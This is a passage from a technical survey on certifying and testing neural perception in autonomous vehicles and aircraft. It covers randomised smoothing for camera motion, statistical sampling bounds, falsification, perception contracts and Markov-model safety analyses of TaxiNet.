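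Fixing the diffusion model's noise would leave only the scene parameters as inputs, but the certificate would then cover only one image per scene. Engineers could also train a small network to copy the diffusion model, as Katz and colleagues did with their convolutional generator. Current verifiers can handle small copies, as the competition's benchmarks with joined networks show. The certificate would apply to the copy, which may not reproduce every detail of the diffusion model's images.

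A video generator that predicts each frame from earlier ones could remove another unrealistic feature of the surrogates. In the taxiing proof, the latent values may change freely from one image to the next, so a dash of the centre line can appear and disappear in ways that do not match the aircraft's movement. With such a generator, however, the earlier frames would become part of the state, and dividing thousands of pixel values into cells is infeasible. Even adding a third ordinary scene parameter with 128 divisions would increase the time for the one-step taxiing proof from 51 machine hours to about nine months.

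Cai and colleagues list video GANs, higher resolution and wider latent ranges among the goals that require faster verification. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) and *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) bring in world models, which predict how a system and its observations change over time. A deterministic model has no latent range to choose, but the proof doesn't cover any variation that the model's inputs don't describe. A stochastic model can represent that variation, but the person doing the verification then has to choose how much of it to cover.

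## Treating the renderer as a black box: sampling and statistical certificates

None of these methods can handle a simulator that ships as compiled code, except through a learned copy. But engineers can still run the simulator on any scene and see how the network responds. Running it on randomly sampled scenes supports guarantees that hold with a stated confidence, without access to the simulator's source code or the network's weights.

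### Counting

Suppose engineers draw random camera positions and angles for the stop-sign example, render each scene and run the network on it. If the network failed in at least 1% of all scenes, each random scene would pass with a probability of at most 0.99. The probability that 299 independent scenes all pass would be at most 0.99²⁹⁹, which is just under 5%. If all 299 do pass, the engineers can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. To show that the rate is below q with confidence 1 − δ, they need n scenes without a failure, where

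(1 − q)ⁿ ≤ δ

A team that wants to allow for one failure has to plan for 473 scenes instead of 299.

The required number of scenes does not depend on the size of the network, the number of scene parameters or how abruptly the image changes. At one second per scene, 299 scenes take five minutes, even with the six parameters for which input splitting would take about 32,000 years. But proving that the failure rate is below one in a million takes three million scenes, or 35 days at the same speed.

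However, counting bounds the share of scenes that fail and cannot rule out a failure in the worst scene. Suppose the classifier misreads the sign whenever the camera points between 0.500 and 0.501 degrees to the left. If the engineers draw angles uniformly from ±1 degree, only one scene in 2,000 falls into this band, and 299 random scenes miss it with a probability of 86%. The failure rate is indeed below 1%, but the classifier is not correct for all s in S. The failures also fall on particular cars, because a mechanic sets each camera's angle once, and a car whose camera points into the band misreads every such sign. To rule out such a band, a verifier would need a proven limit on how fast the output can change between samples, as in Lipschitz optimisation, but it cannot derive one from a closed simulator.

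The failure rate also depends on the distribution the engineers choose. If real cameras point in some directions ten times as often as in the test, a failure rate of 1% in the test can become 10% on the road. Testing many networks also makes it more likely that a bad one passes. If a team tests 20 networks that each fail slightly more than 1% of the time, about one will pass a test meant to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1%. A team that finds a failure and retrains the network needs new scenes for the next test, because the old ones influenced the new network.

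### Voting over random scenes

*Randomised smoothing* uses samples to reach a conclusion about every scene in a range, but it has to change the network. The method began with random noise on pixels, and *TSS* (2020) extended it to the parameters of semantic perturbations such as blur. To classify a scene, the *smoothed network* adds random noise to the scene parameters many times and renders an image each time. It then runs the original network on all the images and returns the most common class.

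Suppose the noise on one parameter follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Let p_A be the probability that the original network votes for the winning class, and p_B the highest probability for any other class. The smoothed network's answer then stays the same for every change smaller than

r = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations from the mean below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. For the stop sign, let σ be 10 centimetres of sideways shift. If *stop* gets 90% of the votes and another class gets 10%, the values of Φ⁻¹ are 1.28 and −1.28, so r is 12.8 centimetres.

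The formula assumes the worst possible arrangement of failures. If 90% of the votes are correct, the original network might be correct at every position up to 12.8 centimetres to the right and wrong at every position beyond. Moving the camera 12.8 centimetres to the right would then put half of the random positions beyond that point, and the vote would be tied. No other arrangement with the same 90% produces a tie after a smaller move. The argument doesn't depend on how the renderer or the network works. It holds even with the jumps that linear bounds can't handle, because the vote averages over positions on both sides of each jump.

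The certificate applies only to the smoothed network, so it does not cover a car that runs the original network without the vote. Suppose the original network misreads the sign only when the camera is between 5 and 6 centimetres to the right. About 3.4% of the random positions are in this interval, so *stop* gets 96.6% of the votes and r is 18 centimetres. The original network still misreads the sign inside that certified range.

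The verifier has to estimate p_A by counting votes, so the certificate holds with a stated confidence. If 1,000 out of 1,000 votes agree, the lower limit on p_A at 99% confidence is 99.54%, and r is 2.6σ. Certifying a wider range takes either many more votes or a larger σ, which exposes the network to more extreme scenes.

The method works most directly for *resolvable* changes, for which two changes in a row have the same effect as a single change of the same type. Increasing brightness by 0.1 and then by 0.2 is the same as increasing it by 0.3, as long as no pixel reaches pure white. Rotating a stored photograph doesn't quite meet this condition, because each rotation averages neighbouring pixels, so two small rotations blur the picture more than one large one. *GSmooth* (2022) extends smoothing to more complex changes and reports similar results to *TSS* for simple ones, such as blur and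 shifts.

*General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, European Conference on Artificial Intelligence, 2024) handles combinations of changes by bounding how quickly the vote can change along a path through the parameter space. The tests used 500 photographs from ImageNet, with 1,000 random samples for each. When the brightness could change by up to 0.2 and the picture could shift by up to 56 pixels, the method certified 46% of the photographs, compared with 2% for *TSS*. When the contrast could change too and shifts were limited to 15 pixels, it certified only 6%. Strong random changes often leave the correct class with less than half of the votes, and the method then can't certify the photograph.

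Rankings of these methods depend heavily on the chosen ranges and noise. Korzh and colleagues found that *GSmooth* certified no photographs against blur and *TSS* certified 59%, whereas the *GSmooth* paper reports similar results for the two. Korzh and colleagues calculate their bound on the vote by numerical approximation, and their stated confidence of 99.9% applies to the count of votes, not to errors in this approximation.

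### Moving the camera at random

These methods change a stored photograph, so they cannot show what a moving camera would uncover. *Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) applies the vote to a camera moving through a three-dimensional scene. Its renderer starts from a *coloured point cloud*, a dense set of points with known positions and colours. It projects every point onto the image and, for each pixel, keeps the colour of the point nearest the camera. Moving the camera twice gives the same view as moving it once to the final position, so the change is resolvable even when hidden surfaces come into view.

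For a camera that shifts by t_x, t_y and t_z and turns by θ about a fixed axis, the certified set is

√((θ/σ_θ)² + (t_x/σ_x)² + (t_y/σ_y)² + (t_z/σ_z)²) < ½(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where each σ is the spread of the random noise on that parameter. The proof adds up shifts and turns separately, but a camera that has turned also shifts in a turned direction. For a movement that combines both, the formula is therefore correct only if the random shifts have the same spread in all the directions that the turn mixes. This doesn't affect the experiments, which change one parameter at a time.

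For these experiments, the team used the robot simulator Webots to build the MetaRoom dataset, which contains 20 everyday objects, each on a small table in a simulated room, with points about 2.5 millimetres apart. The 120 test images show each object from six directions. For each image, the team used 1,000 random camera positions to compute the certificate and another 100 to find the leading class. The results table covers two standard classifiers, with 18 and 50 layers. The first figure in each pair is the share of images the smoothed network classifies correctly without any movement, and the second is the certified share.

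| Camera change | Range | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward and back | ±10 cm | 84.2% / 81.7% | 86.7% / 81.7% |
| Sideways | ±5 cm | 90.0% / 83.3% | 86.7% / 70.8% |
| Up and down | ±5 cm | 89.2% / 81.7% | 94.2% / 89.2% |
| Roll | ±7° | 95.8% / 88.3% | 95.0% / 88.3% |
| Pitch | ±2.5° | 95.0% / 86.7% | 94.2% / 86.7% |
| Yaw | ±2.5° | 92.5% / 91.7% | 99.2% / 96.7% |

In each row, σ equals the limit of the range, so about a third of the random positions lie outside it. To certify an image, roughly 870 of the 1,000 votes must be correct. Training on randomly moved views helped a lot. Without it, ResNet-50's certified share for forward and backward movement was 55.8%.

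These ranges are up to 10,000 times as large as those in the MetaRoom competition benchmark. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the same five researchers proposed that benchmark, and its networks have only four or six layers. But the benchmark requires a proof about the network itself, with no vote and no chance of error. At 99% confidence per image, about one false certificate among the 120 would not be surprising.

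The greater obstacle to practical use is that the smoothed network needs views from many camera positions for every prediction. A car would have to move its camera around in front of every sign or carry a complete coloured point cloud of its current surroundings, including the sign. Hu and colleagues list the need for this point cloud and the amount of computation as limitations.

They also tried the vote on a real robot arm with a camera on its hand, using ten random camera positions per answer and no certificates. The task was to recognise six objects from 114 camera poses in total. A pose counted as a success only if the classifier was right for all ten small movements tested. They report that the vote improved results for all six types of movement. However, the improvement for pitch, from 77.1% to 77.2%, must be a rounding difference, since both figures correspond to 88 of 114 poses.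 For the other movements, the vote gained between one and four poses, which is too few to show a reliable benefit.

### Noise on the pixels, a grid for the camera

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Pixel-wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness against Camera Motion Perturbations*, remove the need to move the camera during use. Their smoothed network takes a single image, makes many copies with random pixel noise and returns the original network's most common answer across them. The usual smoothing formula gives a Euclidean radius R around the image within which this answer stays the same. Such a ball of images describes large camera motions poorly, so the method renders a fine grid of camera positions and makes sure that the balls around the rendered images cover every image in between.

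The method exploits the fact that each pixel changes in jumps. If the grid is fine enough, a pixel jumps at most once between two neighbouring positions. At any position in between, each pixel then has either the value it has in the first image or the value it has in the second. Let D be the distance between those two images. The squared distances from the image in between to its two neighbours add up to D², so the nearer neighbour is at most D/√2 away. The certificate holds if

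max D/√2 < min R

where the maximum is over all pairs of neighbouring images and the minimum is over all images on the grid.

The grid spacing has to be smaller than the shortest camera movement over which any point stays visible in its pixel. This movement can be extremely short, because another point may pass in front almost immediately. To avoid an enormous grid, Hu and colleagues replace the true minimum with a quantile of over 99% across the pixels and then average the number of grid positions over all images. The theorem does not cover the pixels that change faster, so the reported certificates aren't fully proved. Using up to 7,000 grid positions barely changed the certified share, which suggests that the shortcut has little effect, but this result does not complete the proof.

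The table compares the two types of smoothing for forward and backward movement of up to 10 millimetres. The denoiser is a diffusion model that cleans each noisy image before the network classifies it.

| Source of randomness | Renderings | Time per image | Certified | Certified with denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 10,000 | 2,086 s | 49.1% | – |
| Pixels, grid from full point cloud | 3,500 | 173 s | 22.3% | 39.2% |
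| Pixels, approximate grid spacing | 5,100 | 280 s | 22.3% | 39.2% |
| Pixels, grid from one depth image | 5,900 | 480 s | 23.1% | 40.0% |

The "approximately 80% certified accuracy" with 30% of the renderings, reported in the abstract, is relative to the older method's 49.1%, so the actual certified share is 39.2%. That result requires the denoiser, but the timings are for the versions without it. The timed runs also probably used far fewer noisy copies per image than the stated 10,000. With that many copies of each of the 3,500 images, the network would have had to run 35 million times in 173 seconds.

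The saving in renderings also depends on the comparison. The 2022 experiments used 1,000 camera positions per certificate instead of 10,000, and certified 81.7% of the images for movements ten times as large. The older method probably does worse here because both methods use the same classifiers, which were trained with pixel noise. Pixel noise also lowers accuracy when the camera stays still, and with a stronger noise setting the smoothed ResNet-50 then classified only about 31% of the images correctly.

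The grid method also scales badly. With 3,500 positions over 20 millimetres, neighbouring positions are about six thousandths of a millimetre apart, so a range of ±10 centimetres would need 35,000 positions at the same spacing. Varying a second parameter over 3,500 values as well would take about 12 million renderings, whereas the vote over camera positions would need no more samples than before. The grid method's certificate also requires the estimates for all 3,500 images to be correct. For 99% confidence overall, a simple correction would require about 99.9997% confidence for each image.

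The version in the last row chooses the grid spacing using the points visible in one depth image instead of a full point cloud. It assumes that any hidden point lies behind a visible one that projects to nearly the same place. The certificate still needs a picture from every grid position, so the depth image replaces only part of the scene model. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their renderer may differ from real cameras and that they have no real-world tests.

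### From votes to proofs and robot actions

Hu and two colleagues also published a deterministic version at a workshop of the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning. *Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations* argues that probabilistic guarantees are not enough where safety is critical, because some certificates may be false. Its method also renders images from a point cloud at a dense grid of camera positions, but uses linear programming to compute linear bounds on every pixel across the range of camera motion. An ordinary verifier then checks the original network on these bounds, without adding noise or taking a vote.

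The abstract describes the method as sound and complete, and as requiring less computation than smoothing for small movements. It can be complete only for the images the bounds describe, so a counterexample may again be an image that no camera position produces. The tiny movements in the MetaRoom benchmark suggest that such proofs still cover only a very small range. Durand and colleagues, whose bounds need only a photograph and a flat surface, similarly criticise earlier camera-motion work as incomplete and statistical.

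All the experiments in this series concern classification. Hu and colleagues suggest dividing continuous outputs into classes to cover tasks such as depth estimation. For object detection, the property could be that the predicted box overlaps the true one by more than half.

Robot control raises a further problem because two slightly different movements can both be acceptable. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) studies networks that convert camera images directly into a robot's actions. It builds on both types of smoothing but considers the set of actions the network may take instead of the class it returns. Set-based training keeps the output range calculated for a whole set of inputs small, which makes the network more robust and easier to verify. As with smoothing, the guarantee applies only to a network prepared in this way.

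### Searching for failures

Engineers who mainly want to find mistakes can search for a scene that violates a property instead of choosing scenes at random. This search is called *falsification*. Scenic is a programming language for describing the scenes to search. A Scenic program might place a parked car 10 to 30 metres ahead, turn it by up to 10 degrees and draw the time of day uniformly between morning and evening. Each run of the program produces one scene, which X-Plane, Webots or the driving simulator CARLA can simulate. The program also defines the distribution of scenes explicitly, which a counting bound requires.

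VerifAI, an open-source toolkit that accompanies Scenic, can search these scenes for failures or sample them to estimate how often the system fails. Mitra and colleagues report that engineers have used the two tools on an aircraft taxiing system and on a full-scale autonomous car, in simulation and on the road.

A single simulation of a long scenario can take hours or days. A method by Yalcinkaya and colleagues, which VerifAI includes, cuts the scenario into shorter parts that can run in parallel and combines the results. For example, if a drive has three stages and each has at most a 1% chance of failing, the whole drive has at most a 3% chance of failing. This requires the test of each stage to start from the situations in which the previous stage actually ends. If each of the three bounds has a 5% chance of being wrong, the combined bound has up to a 15% chance of being wrong.

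Engineers can also narrow the search to scenes where a mistake would matter. Dreossi and colleagues first replace the perception network with a simple function and find situations where a wrong answer would make a safe drive unsafe. They then test the real network only in those situations. Mitra and colleagues report that this approach found failures in driving systems whose networks have hundreds of millions of parameters, more than any network in the competition's vision benchmarks.

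If the renderer is differentiable, gradients can guide the search. This takes access to the renderer's code, so it does not work with a closed simulator. Jain and colleagues, whose best gradient method halved a classifier's accuracy, look for the smallest change π to the scene parameters θ that changes the network's answer:

minimise ‖π‖ such that F(R(θ + π)) ≠ F(R(θ))

Applying the chain rule through the network F and the renderer R gives the gradient of the network's error with respect to the scene parameters, so standard pixel attacks need only small changes to work on these parameters.

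Their other two gradient methods lowered the accuracy less, to 52.9% and 65.7%. The effect varied widely between classes. Under the strongest attack, the classifier still recognised 88% of the aircraft, but the share of buses it recognised fell from 97% to zero. When objects could be turned by up to 43 degrees, random sampling lowered the accuracy to 58.2%, and Halton sampling, which spreads its points evenly, lowered it further than any gradient method. Sampling can therefore be better than gradients at finding failures in a wide range, but gradients can find smaller changes that look more realistic. The failures found on one classifier also fooled another, and adding them to the training data made the classifier more robust.

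A single failure disproves the property for the renderer. Anyone can confirm the failure by rendering the same scene and running the network, without trusting the search method. If the renderer uses random numbers, the report of the failure must include the ones that produced the image. The failure also shows engineers which scene parameter values led to the error. It does not show how common such failures are, and the network may correctly classify a real camera image of the same scene.

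A search that finds no failures proves much less, because it may have missed a narrow band of them. A gradient search can also get stuck in one part of the range or find no useful gradient at a sharp edge. An unsuccessful search does not establish a low failure rate either, because the counting formula assumes that each scene comes independently from the chosen distribution. If a search picks each of 299 scenes based on earlier results, most of them may be nearly identical. To claim a failure rate below 1%, engineers still need to draw 299 new random scenes and find no failures.

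## Leaving out the pixels: contracts and error models for perception

Counting wrong answers on random scenes gives only a rough idea of whether a vehicle is safe, because a controller can correct one bad estimate when the next image arrives, while a small error that recurs can push a car off the road. Proofs with learned generators follow the vehicle through time, but the verifier still has to carry bounds through every pixel. Another group of methods avoids pixels by treating the scene, camera and network as one unit that turns the true state s, such as the car's position, into an estimate ŝ. These methods describe only how ŝ relates to s.

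### A contract between perception and control

In a perception contract, this relation, M(s, ŝ), specifies which estimates ŝ are acceptable in each true state s. The simplest version is |s − ŝ| ≤ r, with the same limit r everywhere. A safety proof then has two parts. *Conformance* means that the estimates satisfy M in every state and environment under consideration. *Correctness* means that the vehicle stays safe as long as the estimates satisfy M.

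Suppose a car is s metres to the right of its lane's centre and must stay within 1 metre of it. At each step, the controller corrects half the estimated offset, so the next offset is s − ŝ/2. The car stays in its lane if

2s − 2 ≤ ŝ ≤ 2s + 2

At the centre, the estimate may be wrong by up to 2 metres in either direction. At the right-hand limit, where s = 1, ŝ may lie between 0 and 4, so the network may underestimate the offset by up to 1 metre but overestimate it by up to 3. A single error bound for all states would have to be 1 metre. A network can therefore satisfy a contract that varies with s even if it fails to meet a uniform bound.

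The correctness proof contains neither images nor a network, so engineers can use established tools for control systems. Conformance is harder to establish. Mitra and colleagues point out that a network verifier cannot check M, because M relates the network's output to the true state s, while the network's input is an image. To prove conformance, a verifier would also need the renderer g, and the statement would again be about p(g(s)). Without a model of g, engineers can only test conformance on images whose true state they know.

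### Safe light for an automated landing

In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) used such a contract to search for light conditions in which an aircraft can land using a camera. A neural network finds key points of the runway in each image, and a geometric algorithm uses them to calculate the aircraft's position and angles. The simulated approach starts 2.3 kilometres from the touchdown point at a height of 120 metres, and the aircraft must stay within a corridor that narrows towards the runway. The search covers ambient light from 0.2 to 1.2, where 1.0 is the normal level, and sun angles from −0.1 to 0.6 radians relative to the runway.

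The algorithm, DaRePC, works as follows:

1. It samples aircraft states and light conditions, renders the images and records the estimates.
2. It fits a contract in the form of a ball of acceptable estimates for each state. Ordinary regression gives the centre, and quantile regression gives a radius large enough to include a chosen share of the samples.
3. It calculates every state the aircraft could reach if all estimates stayed within these balls.
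4. If the reachable states stay in the corridor, the search ends. If at some time they all lie outside, the algorithm reports a counterexample. Otherwise it splits the set of starting states, removes light conditions with poor estimates and fits a new contract.

After 12 rounds, the remaining conditions formed an irregular region. Many conditions with ambient light below 0.6 or above 1.15 had dropped out. A region with nearly normal ambient light and the sun at 0.25 to 0.4 radians had also dropped out, because glare hid the key points. The estimates were reliable at the same sun angles when ambient light was only 0.4 to 0.6, because the sun made up for the dim surroundings. Engineers would be unlikely to find this pattern by varying one condition at a time.

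The team then simulated 30 landings in the remaining conditions, and all stayed in the corridor. In the conditions the search had removed, 8 of 10 landings left the corridor. For a second set of starting positions, the algorithm reported a counterexample, and all 30 simulated landings from those positions failed.

These results help identify dangerous lighting conditions, but they do not prove that the others are safe. The correctness proof requires every estimate to satisfy the contract, but the team aimed for only 90% conformance and measured 92.4%. In the 30 safe landings, 410 of 30,000 estimates violated the contract, or about 14 per flight. One flight also left the set of reachable states computed for the proof. On their own, 30 landings without a failure show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 10%.

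The stated confidence in the 90% figure has a gap too. Li and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which requires

n = ln(1/δ)/(2ε²)

samples to keep the measured conformance from exceeding the true one by more than ε, with confidence 1 − δ. For ε = 1% and δ = 0.1%, this gives about 34,500, and they used 40,000. But the inequality applies to a contract chosen before sampling, whereas the printed algorithm fits the contract to the same samples. With so many samples the effect is probably small, and a separate test set would remove it.

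A second study tested a racing drone in a simulator built from a neural radiance field, with varying fog and light. The drone's perception was so sensitive that the team lowered the conformance target to 70%. All 20 simulated flights succeeded in the conditions the team found safe, and 19 of 20 failed outside them.

### Error bounds from a calibration set

*Conformal prediction* sets an error limit r using n images that were not used in training. Engineers calculate the error |s − ŝ| for each image and sort the errors from smallest to largest. The limit r is the error in position (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. If the next image comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to take any rank among all n + 1 errors, so it is at most r with probability at least 1 − δ. With 99 images and δ = 10%, r is the 90th smallest error. This guarantee holds for any network and any distribution of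 errors.

The guarantee covers only one image, so keeping 100 estimates from a drive within the limit with 95% probability requires a stricter guarantee for each. Dividing the allowed 5% failure probability equally among them gives 0.05% each. This requires at least 1,999 calibration images, and with exactly that number r is the largest error among them. The probability is also an average over all states, so estimates may nearly always stay within the limit at the centre of the lane but often exceed it near the edge. If the controller's mistakes take the car to the edge more often than in the calibration data, the guarantee no longer applies.

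Mitra and colleagues describe work by Yang, Pappas and colleagues that builds conformal bounds into a controller. For a simulated racing car with noisy laser measurements, the method guaranteed safety with 75% probability. It could also use camera images if suitable calibration data were available.

### From a confusion matrix to a Markov model

A contract specifies which estimates are permitted, but not how often each occurs. Calculating the probability of an accident requires those frequencies. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) take them from a *confusion matrix*, a table that counts how often a network gives each answer for each true class.

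A small example shows the calculation. Suppose an aircraft is either at the centre of a taxiway or near its edge. If the network returns "centre", the controller goes straight, which keeps a centred aircraft in place but takes one near the edge off the taxiway. If it returns "edge", the controller steers, which brings an aircraft back from the edge but moves a centred one towards it. In tests, the network misread 10 of 100 images taken at the centre and 20 of 100 taken near the edge. If c and e are the probabilities of being at the centre and near the edge, then after one step

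c′ = 0.9c + 0.8e

e′ = 0.1c

and the aircraft leaves the taxiway with probability 0.2e. This is a *Markov model*, in which the next state depends only on the current one. Starting at the centre, the probability of having left the taxiway is 2% after two steps, 3.8% after three and 30% after 20.

The frequencies come from only 200 images, so they are uncertain. Standard 95% confidence intervals put one error rate between 4.9% and 17.6% and the other between 12.7% and 29.2%. Both intervals are right with at least 90% confidence, and if they are, the probability of leaving the taxiway over 20 steps is between 11% and 59%.

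Păsăreanu and colleagues applied the method to TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that estimates an aircraft's offset and heading from 360 × 200-pixel colour images. They divided the offset into five classes and the heading into three, and counted the network's predictions on 11,108 images. The table shows the result for heading.

| True heading | Images | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
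|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

The team combined these probabilities with simple models of the controller and the aircraft. PRISM, a *probabilistic model checker*, then calculated the chance that the aircraft moves more than 8 metres from the centre line or turns more than 35 degrees. One calculation for 30 steps took less than 0.1 seconds, but the tool for computing confidence intervals could not go beyond four steps within two hours.

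The intervals also leave out errors that never occurred in the data. The network classified none of the 2,101 left-heading images as right-heading, but this shows only, with 95% confidence, that the rate of this error is below about 0.14%. Even at such a low rate, the error could matter because it may steer an aircraft further in the wrong direction.

A run-time check can reduce the error rate. Păsăreanu and colleagues extracted rules from the network's internal values that indicate when an estimate is likely to be wrong. About 82% of the images passed, and heading accuracy on these was 76%, up from 70% without the check. If an image fails, the system takes another, and it aborts if images keep failing. In the model, the check made both kinds of accident less likely.

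### Deriving what the network must do

Engineers can also reverse the procedure and calculate which estimates the rest of the system can tolerate. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) first checks the controller and the vehicle with perfect estimates, which exposes errors unrelated to perception. It then derives the *weakest assumption*, which allows exactly the sequences of estimates that keep the system safe. If the network satisfies this assumption, the whole system is safe.

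In the two-state example, any estimate is acceptable at the centre, but near the edge the network must return "edge". This gives the network's developers a specific requirement to train and test against. In the matrix above, 20 of 100 edge images violate it.

The assumption can also serve as a monitor while the vehicle is moving, but the monitor receives only the estimates. These are enough in the example, where an aircraft that starts at the centre moves to the edge after one "edge" estimate and needs a second to return. Every "edge" estimate at the centre must therefore be followed by another, and a monitor can stop the aircraft if the next estimate is "centre". In a real system, wind or uneven ground can make the true state uncertain, so the monitor must also reject some harmless sequences.

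A perception contract is harder to use this way because checking M(s, ŝ) requires the true state. Mitra and colleagues describe a remedy by Sun, Yang and Mitra, who invert the contract. Their method calculates which true states could have produced a given estimate, and the controller can then choose an action that accounts for all of them.

### Separating bright from dark

The Markov model draws a new, independent error at every step, but real errors often share a cause that lasts for several steps. Suppose an aircraft leaves the taxiway only after three misreadings in a row. If each misreading has an independent probability of 20%, the aircraft leaves the taxiway in 0.8% of cases. If low sun causes all the misreadings and lasts for the whole manoeuvre, the probability is close to 20%.

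Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) reduce this problem in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* by building a separate model for each condition. They divided the TaxiNet images into bright and dark. The network estimated the heading correctly in 91% of the bright images but 54% of the dark ones. The table gives the highest probability that the aircraft strays too far from the centre line over two stretches of 20 steps, if the probability that it starts centred and straight is at least 90%.

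| Light in the two stretches | Probability of error |
|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, dark | 55.1% |
| One model for all images | 30.7% |

The single model overstates the risk tenfold in bright light and understates it by almost half in the dark. Separate models for each condition still treat errors within that condition as independent, so they don't account for a skid mark or dirty lens that causes the same mistake in every image.

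To combine stretches, Watson and colleagues summarise each one by a matrix A and a vector b. A contains the probabilities of moving from each safe state to each other safe state, and b contains the probability of an error from each starting state. Two stretches in a row have the summary

(A₁A₂, b₁ + A₁b₂)

so the model checker needs to analyse each condition only once. This took 80 seconds for TaxiNet. The same method found that a simulated racing car with a laser scanner failed in up to 34% of runs through four left turns, but in at most 7% through four right turns.

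If the order of conditions is unknown, the team looks for a restriction on the starting probabilities that still holds after every type of stretch. If each stretch then fails with a probability of at most ε, k stretches in any order fail with a probability of at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. The paper's example wrongly gives ε as 0.15. Starting probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 for the two states satisfy the restriction but give a failure probability of 0.17. Correcting this error raises the bound for ten stretches from 80% to 84% but doesn't affect the rule.

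### Checking the model in a new environment

A model built from one dataset may not fit the place where the vehicle will operate. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, therefore separate verification from a later validation step. They first build a Markov model that gives each probability a confidence interval instead of a single value. PRISM then calculates the lowest probability of success consistent with these intervals. The resulting guarantee is that, with a stated confidence in the data, the system succeeds with at least the calculated probability.

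To validate the old model in the new environment, the team collects estimates there and calculates which error probabilities are plausible for each cell of the state space. The confidence that the old model still applies in a cell is the share of these plausible values that lies within the old intervals. If this confidence is high, the earlier safety result carries over without a new proof.

In the main experiment, a simulated agent moves towards a target whose position it estimates with noise. The state space has 576 cells, with 200 estimates in each. Starting from the far corner, the agent had a calculated success probability of at least 69%. In four new datasets from an unchanged environment, the agent always succeeded, and the validation confidence was between 65% and 78%. In ten environments with a large constant error in the estimates, the success rate was 51% or lower and the validation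 confidence was zero.

This separates the two groups perfectly, but it is an easy test. Peper and colleagues left out smaller shifts because they could not determine whether the shifted environments should count as different. Engineers would most need a validation method in those cases.

The reported confidence is also weaker than the theorem suggests. The theorem requires the whole model to fit, but the reported value is the median over all cells, so up to half of them may fit worse. Even the lowest value would not be enough, because if each of 576 cells fits independently with 99% confidence, all of them fit with only 0.3% confidence. The intervals used for verification have a similar problem, because the printed algorithm adjusts them for the number of possible estimates in a cell but not for the number of cells.

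A second experiment uses images of a car that has to climb a hill, and alters them with random pixel noise rather than changes to the scene. The starting states for which the paper reports a success probability of 99.9% are also close to the goal. In one of them, the car is already moving at top speed and needs about four steps to get there. Peper and colleagues name scalability as the main limitation, because smaller cells give tighter results but make the model larger.

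### Any network, but no particular image

For all these methods, the computation needed to check safety depends on the number of states and possible estimates, not on the network or the renderer. TaxiNet's images contain 216,000 values, compared with 128 in those used by the taxiing controller that Katz and colleagues verified with a learned generator. The landing system combines a neural network with a geometric algorithm, and Li and colleagues describe it as well beyond what network verifiers can handle. A contract also reduces the work of verifying a retrained network, because only the conformance test has to be repeated, and the correctness proof still holds if the new network satisfies the old contract.

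Engineers who use a contract give up any guarantee about an individual image, as they do when they count results on random scenes. A contract based only on the current state can also miss other causes of error. The racing drone's estimate also depends on earlier images, so the same position can produce different errors on different routes. Li and colleagues therefore sampled along the planned path, which makes the contract specific to that path.

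The data also have to cover states that a well-controlled vehicle rarely visits. An aircraft near the edge of a taxiway may be the most important case and the one with the fewest images. Mitra and colleagues note that images with known true states are easy to obtain in simulation but expensive in the real world. Where a model of the renderer exists, pixel-level proofs could fill some of these gaps. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest formally proving the zeros in a confusion matrix, for example that the network never reads a left-heading image as right-heading. The Markov model could then exclude that error within the proved range of scenes, even if few test images cover them.

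## From rendered images to the real camera

A proof that TaxiNet never reads a left heading as a right one would hold for images produced by a renderer g, but on the aircraft the network receives photographs from a camera. Let c(s, w) be the photograph of a scene with parameters s, where w is everything the scene model omits, such as dirt on the lens or a cloud in front of the sun. A certificate covers this photograph only if it belongs to the set of images the verifier analysed for s. It can fall outside that set in three ways: the renderer in use may produce different images from the one in the proof, the real scene may differ from the modelled one, or s may lie outside the range S.

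### The renderer on paper and the renderer in use

Most proofs ignore the renderer's rounding errors, which are usually tiny. Single-precision numbers between 512 and 1,024 are about 0.00006 apart, so in an image 1,920 pixels wide, rounding can move a corner by about a ten-thousandth of a pixel. In rendering steps whose output varies smoothly, this changes a colour by far less than one of the 256 brightness levels. But if the corner lies very close to the border between two pixel columns, rounding can put it in the wrong column and change a pixel's colour completely.

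With the 1,920-pixel camera described earlier and a corner ten metres away, this can happen only within a thousandth of a millimetre of the camera position where the corner moves from one pixel column to the next. A verifier that lists image-invariant regions could account for this with little extra computation by letting neighbouring regions overlap slightly and checking both images in the overlap.

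Smoothed edges cause a much larger difference than rounding does. Suppose the renderer in the proof colours each pixel according to its centre, while the one in use blends colours along edges. If the edge between the stop sign's white border (0.9) and the background (0.2) passes right next to a pixel's centre, the first renderer returns 0.9 or 0.2 and the second returns about 0.55, a difference of about 0.35. To remove this difference, the verifier has to analyse the blending as well. Graphics cards and drivers may also blend and filter differently, so a certificate strictly applies to one configuration.

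Neither renderer runs on the road, so the important difference there is between the analysed images and the camera's images. The network does run on the road, so its rounding errors still matter.

### Scenes and conditions outside the model

Some differences between the modelled and real scenes are small, such as a sign that has faded a little or stands two centimetres from its modelled position. Others have no useful bound. If a van parks in front of the sign, correcting the colours does not make the old certificate apply. Rain on the lens can blur part of the image and leave the rest sharp.

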